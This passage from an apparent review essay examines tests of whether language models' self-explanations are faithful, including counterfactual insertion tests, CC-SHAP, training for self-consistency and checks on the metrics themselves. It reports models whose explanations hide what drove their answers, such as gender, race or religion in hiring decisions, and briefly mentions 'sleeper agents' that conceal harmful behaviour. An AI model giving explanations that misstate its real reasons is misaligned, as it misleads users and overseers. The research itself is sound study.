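| Llama 2 70B | 29.3% | 0.411 | 24.1% | 0.083 | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations have CCT scores close to zero because they repeat much of the question, and so mention influential and uninfluential words almost equally often. Yet they look the most faithful by the original test. Even the best CCT score, 0.411, means that the size of an insertion's effect accounts for only about 17% of the variation in whether the explanation mentions the insertion.

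Both tests check only whether the explanation contains the word or another form of it, not what the explanation says about it. An illogical explanation can therefore score well if it contains the right words, and a sound one can lose credit for using a synonym. Atanasova and colleagues found no paraphrased insertions in 800 explanations they checked by hand, but those came from small models trained on short human explanations. A current model is more likely to rephrase its input.

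### What changes with model size

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extended the work to 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They ran each of the 41 instruction-tuned models under 20 combinations of prompt settings.

The first finding is that using probabilities adds little to the CCT, which corrects the researchers' own earlier emphasis on them. They tried a simpler score, the phi-CCT, which ignores probabilities and records only whether the answer changed. It accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT across models, datasets and prompts, while the original counterfactual test accounted for 9%. The CCT's improvement over the original test came mainly from also counting mentions of words that had no effect.

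Another drawback of correlation is that it depends on how many insertions change the answer. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the influential words and 20% of the others. If half of the insertions change the answer, the phi-CCT is 0.60. If only 5% do, it falls to about 0.31, although the explanations are no worse. Random insertions seldom change an answer, so this problem arises in practice.

To avoid the problem, the researchers treat an explanation as a classifier that picks out influential words. They ask the same model for concise and for comprehensive explanations, and plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential ones. The area under this curve is the F-AUROC. The explanations in the example above would score 0.80 in both cases, while explanations that mention words regardless of their effect score 0.5.

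On every measure, larger models within a family were more faithful, and so were models that did better on the tasks. The trend was clearest for the F-AUROC. This is the broadest evidence available on the question. Parcalabescu and Frank compared 11 models and could neither detect nor rule out an effect of size.

However, the trend does not show that larger models have better access to their own reasoning. A more capable model's answer is probably more likely to change for a sensible reason, which a plausible explanation would include anyway. In an example from the 2025 study, a teacher warns her students to be quiet in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she wants her class to enjoy the trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer from neutral to contradiction, and the explanation included the word. Any competent reader could have given that explanation without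 knowing how the model worked.

Adding words that should not affect the answer is a more revealing test. In one example with the same model, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors." The model first answered neutral, explaining that the man might be sweeping inside a building. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", the probability of neutral fell from 99.8% to 6.1%, and the model answered entailment, explaining that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Larger models could score higher on average because such cases are rarer, even if their explanations are no better when these cases do occur.

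### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

All of these tests compare outputs, which is why Parcalabescu and Frank call them tests of self-consistency. A model that has learned to imitate both answers and explanations might compute the two separately. As an extreme case, they mention "sleeper agents", models that conceal harmful behaviour behind outputs that agree on the surface. Conversely, a model might use the same parameters to produce two contradictory answers. Parcalabescu and Frank see no agreed standard for how much the two computations must have in common, even when the parameters are fully accessible.

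They also ran the existing tests on the same models and five tasks, which nobody had done before. The tests gave different results for the same models and data, which makes it hard to treat them all as measures of one property, although they cover different kinds of explanation. Besides the planted-hint tests, other tests put a mistake into the chain of thought to see whether the answer depends on it. A model can ignore the mistake because the question was easy enough to answer without the chain of thought.

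Siegel and colleagues reply that an intervention does reveal something about a model's reasoning. If changing a word changes the output, the reasoning depends on that word in that context, and an explanation may or may not reflect this dependence. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test. One well-known method searched a model's internal activations for signs of what the model treats as true, but later work found that it often picked up unrelated features.

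Defenders of these tests also reply that, in practice, behaviour is the only evidence outsiders have about many commercial models. Outsiders can send text and read the response, but they cannot inspect the parameters, and Siegel and colleagues note that even the probabilities of the possible answers are not always available. The phi-CCT needs only the output text, so it can test models that do not provide the probabilities the CCT requires.

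This reply justifies using the tests but does not make a good score more informative. A failed test is useful whatever is happening inside the model. If an applicant's religion changes a loan decision and the explanation never mentions religion, the explanation has misled the applicant about the decision. Siegel and colleagues cite a study that used pairs of inputs in this way on eight leading models. In tasks such as hiring and university admissions, it found that gender, race, religion and even the formality of the writing affected the models' answers without being mentioned in their explanations. A passed test is weaker evidence, because a model may mention a word just because it is repeating the question.

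### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. They argue that the two sets should be similar if the explanation is faithful. The measure needs no specially written changes to the input.

The estimates are Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing a payoff fairly among a group of players. The method hides some of the words, adds one back, and records how much the probability of the model's output rises. It averages this over the different sets of words that could already be visible. Suppose a model gives "entailment" the following probabilities when it sees only some of two keywords:

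| Visible words | Probability of "entailment" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 |
| "animals" | 0.60 |
| "outdoors" | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The contribution of "animals" is the average of its effect alone and its effect when "outdoors" is already visible:

½ × [(0.60 − 0.33) + (0.90 − 0.50)] = 0.335.

The same calculation gives 0.235 for "outdoors". The two contributions add up to 0.57, which is exactly the rise from 0.33 to 0.90.

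An explanation has many words, so CC-SHAP calculates contributions to each of them and combines the results into one set. For example, an answer might depend 60% on "animals" and 40% on "outdoors", while the explanation "A dog is an animal" depends 70% on "dogs" and 30% on "animals". The cosine similarity of these two sets is 0.33, where 1 means the proportions are identical. The measure would therefore detect the keyword model described at the start.

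CC-SHAP gives a graded score, works whether the explanation comes before or after the answer, and does not require researchers to judge whether an explanation mentions something in other words. Of the existing tests, it agreed most with the counterfactual test. Parcalabescu and Frank also found that chat models were more self-consistent than their base models.

They describe CC-SHAP as only a small step towards measuring faithfulness, which seems right. It estimates Shapley values by hiding parts of the input and observing how the output changes, so it does not examine the model's computation. It also ignores what the explanation claims. "A dog is an animal" and "A dog is not an animal" might depend on the same input words and receive similar scores.

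The method is also slow. The number of possible sets of visible words doubles with every word added, so the method samples a small fraction of them. According to *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, it still takes more than four minutes per example, and Parcalabescu and Frank tested only 100 examples.

### Training a model to agree with itself

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* replaces Shapley values with two estimates that need less computation, so that models can be trained on the result. LIME hides random parts of the input and fits a simple model to the effects. Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) uses the model's internal gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. The paper uses both methods to score about 428,000 explanations of more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions.

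For each answer, a model wrote five explanations. The researchers ranked the input words by their importance for the answer and for each explanation, then compared each explanation's ranking with the answer's using Spearman's correlation. They then trained the model to prefer the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, with LIME used to measure word importance.

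| Explanation, out of five | Before training | After preference training | After ordinary finetuning on the best explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.050 | 0.079 | −0.035 |
| Average | 0.182 | 0.206 | 0.107 |
| Best | 0.313 | 0.335 | 0.245 |

Preference training helped, but agreement remained low. Percentages make some of the gains look larger than they are. The researchers write that training nearly doubled the score of the worst explanations on another dataset, but the score went from −0.019 to 0.018, and both values indicate almost no correlation. With a Qwen model, the score of the worst explanations went from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

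A more serious problem is that the two estimates do not agree on which explanations are good. When LIME and LIG each ranked the same five explanations for 10,880 questions, they chose the same best explanation only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would produce the same figures on average. Unless the researchers calculated the overlap differently, the two methods agreed no better than chance on these measures, although the researchers call the agreement moderate.

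Training with one method mostly failed to improve scores under the other. The researchers conclude that the two methods capture different notions of importance, and that users should choose the one that suits their purpose. They reject the idea that the models had learned to exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity improved even though training used only rank correlation. This argument is weak because both scores came from the same estimates of importance, so an error in those estimates could raise both. Without a way to tell which estimate is right, a higher score cannot show that the explanations became more faithful.

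The agreement scores were also almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Average rank correlations for right and wrong answers differed by at most 0.011.

### How researchers test the tests

If two measures disagree, at least one may be wrong, and comparing them won't show which. Researchers have tried several kinds of independent check.

One way to check a measure of faithfulness is to ask whether a model could score well with explanations that provide no information. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model can get a perfect score on the original counterfactual test even when the words its explanations mention have no relation to the words that affect its answers. The expected score of such a model is 0 on the CCT and phi-CCT and 0.5 on the F-AUROC, the lowest value that measure can take. These proofs rule out one way of cheating, but they don't show that a high score identifies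 a faithful explanation.

The formula for a score can also make a poor result look good. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the tests to models that take images as input. Its yes-or-no score is 1 minus the share of all examples in which changing the input changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention the change to the input. If only 3% of input changes affect the answer and the explanations mention none of them, the score is still 0.97. The researchers therefore also report how often explanations mention the input change when the answer changes, which would be 0% in this example.

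Another way to test a metric is to score explanations that are bound to be poor. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) does this for natural language inference by giving an explanation generator only one of its three usual inputs (the premise, the hypothesis and the label). A good metric should give these explanations lower scores. But an explanation written without the premise is likely to be bad in many ways, so a metric could pass by detecting irrelevance rather than unfaithfulness. The researchers also acknowledge that even the comparison explanations, generated from all three inputs, may not be faithful.

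In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava test faithfulness metrics on cases where the cause of an answer is known, checking whether a metric gives the faithful explanation a better score than an unfaithful one. They draw on knowledge editing, a group of techniques for changing a particular fact stored in a model.

Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then asks whether the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are in the same city. The model answers yes. "Both are in Rome" is the faithful explanation, while "Both are in Paris" supports the same answer but does not match the edit. Each explanation contains one false claim, so a metric cannot identify the faithful one by choosing the more truthful one. Choosing at random would select the faithful explanation half the time, so the baseline is 50%.

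This check comes closer than the others to providing the ground truth that tests of faithfulness normally lack, but it relies on the edit working as intended. An edit can fail to carry over to related questions, and the model might have answered yes for some other reason. Success would also show only that a metric can detect when a single, planted fact caused the answer. A vague social bias or a combination of many small influences could be harder to detect.

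Sun's thesis also includes a framework, FaithMATE, for examining how reliable existing metrics are for chain-of-thought explanations.

### When metrics choose different explanations

Disagreement between metrics matters in practice when researchers use them to select explanations. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning*, tested whether including explained examples in a prompt improved a model's answers to new questions. Across six benchmarks and four models, they compared explanations written by people, by the model itself and by another language model.

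Adding explanations often improved accuracy on tasks where the model had to choose a label. Explanations written by another language model often worked about as well as human ones. On mathematical problems, the benefits depended more on the model and on who had written the explanation.

The researchers then ranked the model's own explanations with two faithfulness metrics, one from Shailya and colleagues and one from Madsen and colleagues. The two rankings could differ substantially, so the examples chosen for the prompt depended on the metric. Using the highest-scoring explanations improved accuracy slightly on average but reduced it for some combinations of metric, task and model.

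These gains do not validate either metric. An explanation can help a model answer new questions without describing how the model reached an earlier answer. Moreover, the explanations the researchers ranked justified answers the model had not originally given, because they chose examples it had got wrong and had it write new explanations for the correct answers. This was a reasonable way to make them comparable with the other explanations, which also justified correct answers, but it means the study provides little evidence about whether explanations faithfully describe the model's original decisions.

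### Are the tests suitable for language models?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper with no new experiments, goes further and argues that existing faithfulness evaluations are unsuitable for self-explanations. Besides the variation between runs mentioned earlier, it raises two objections to changing the input.

Tiny differences in wording, spacing or punctuation can change a language model's answer. Removing a comma may change it, and so may asking for an explanation. An inserted word could therefore change the answer for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), which uses the counterfactual test, has GPT write 20 insertions for each item to try to avoid awkward ones. But the position paper warns that text from a language model may contain hidden patterns that the model under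 test can exploit.

Deleting words from the input causes other problems. After researchers remove every word that expresses sentiment from a text, a model may still predict the sentiment, possibly by relying on knowledge from its training instead of the input. It may also refuse to answer because the text no longer makes sense.

These objections describe real sources of error, but researchers can control for some of them. They can repeat each question, as suggested for the moral dilemmas, and insert irrelevant words to see how often any disturbance changes the answer. Siegel and colleagues reduced random variation by always taking the model's most probable next word and keeping the examples in the prompt the same before and after each insertion. They also filtered out the least sensible insertions, though some odd ones remained.

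If a comma changes the answer, that is also a fact about what drove it. When a stray word decides the label and the explanation gives a thoughtful reason instead, the explanation has left out something important, even if nobody would expect a model to report it. The position paper accepts that an explanation is unfaithful if it attributes the answer to certain words and the answer stays the same without them. This judgement depends on changing the input, which is the approach the paper criticises.

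The paper favors judging explanations by whether they are actionable, meaning that they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. But it also argues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so anyone who judges explanations this way would still need a way to check whether they are faithful.
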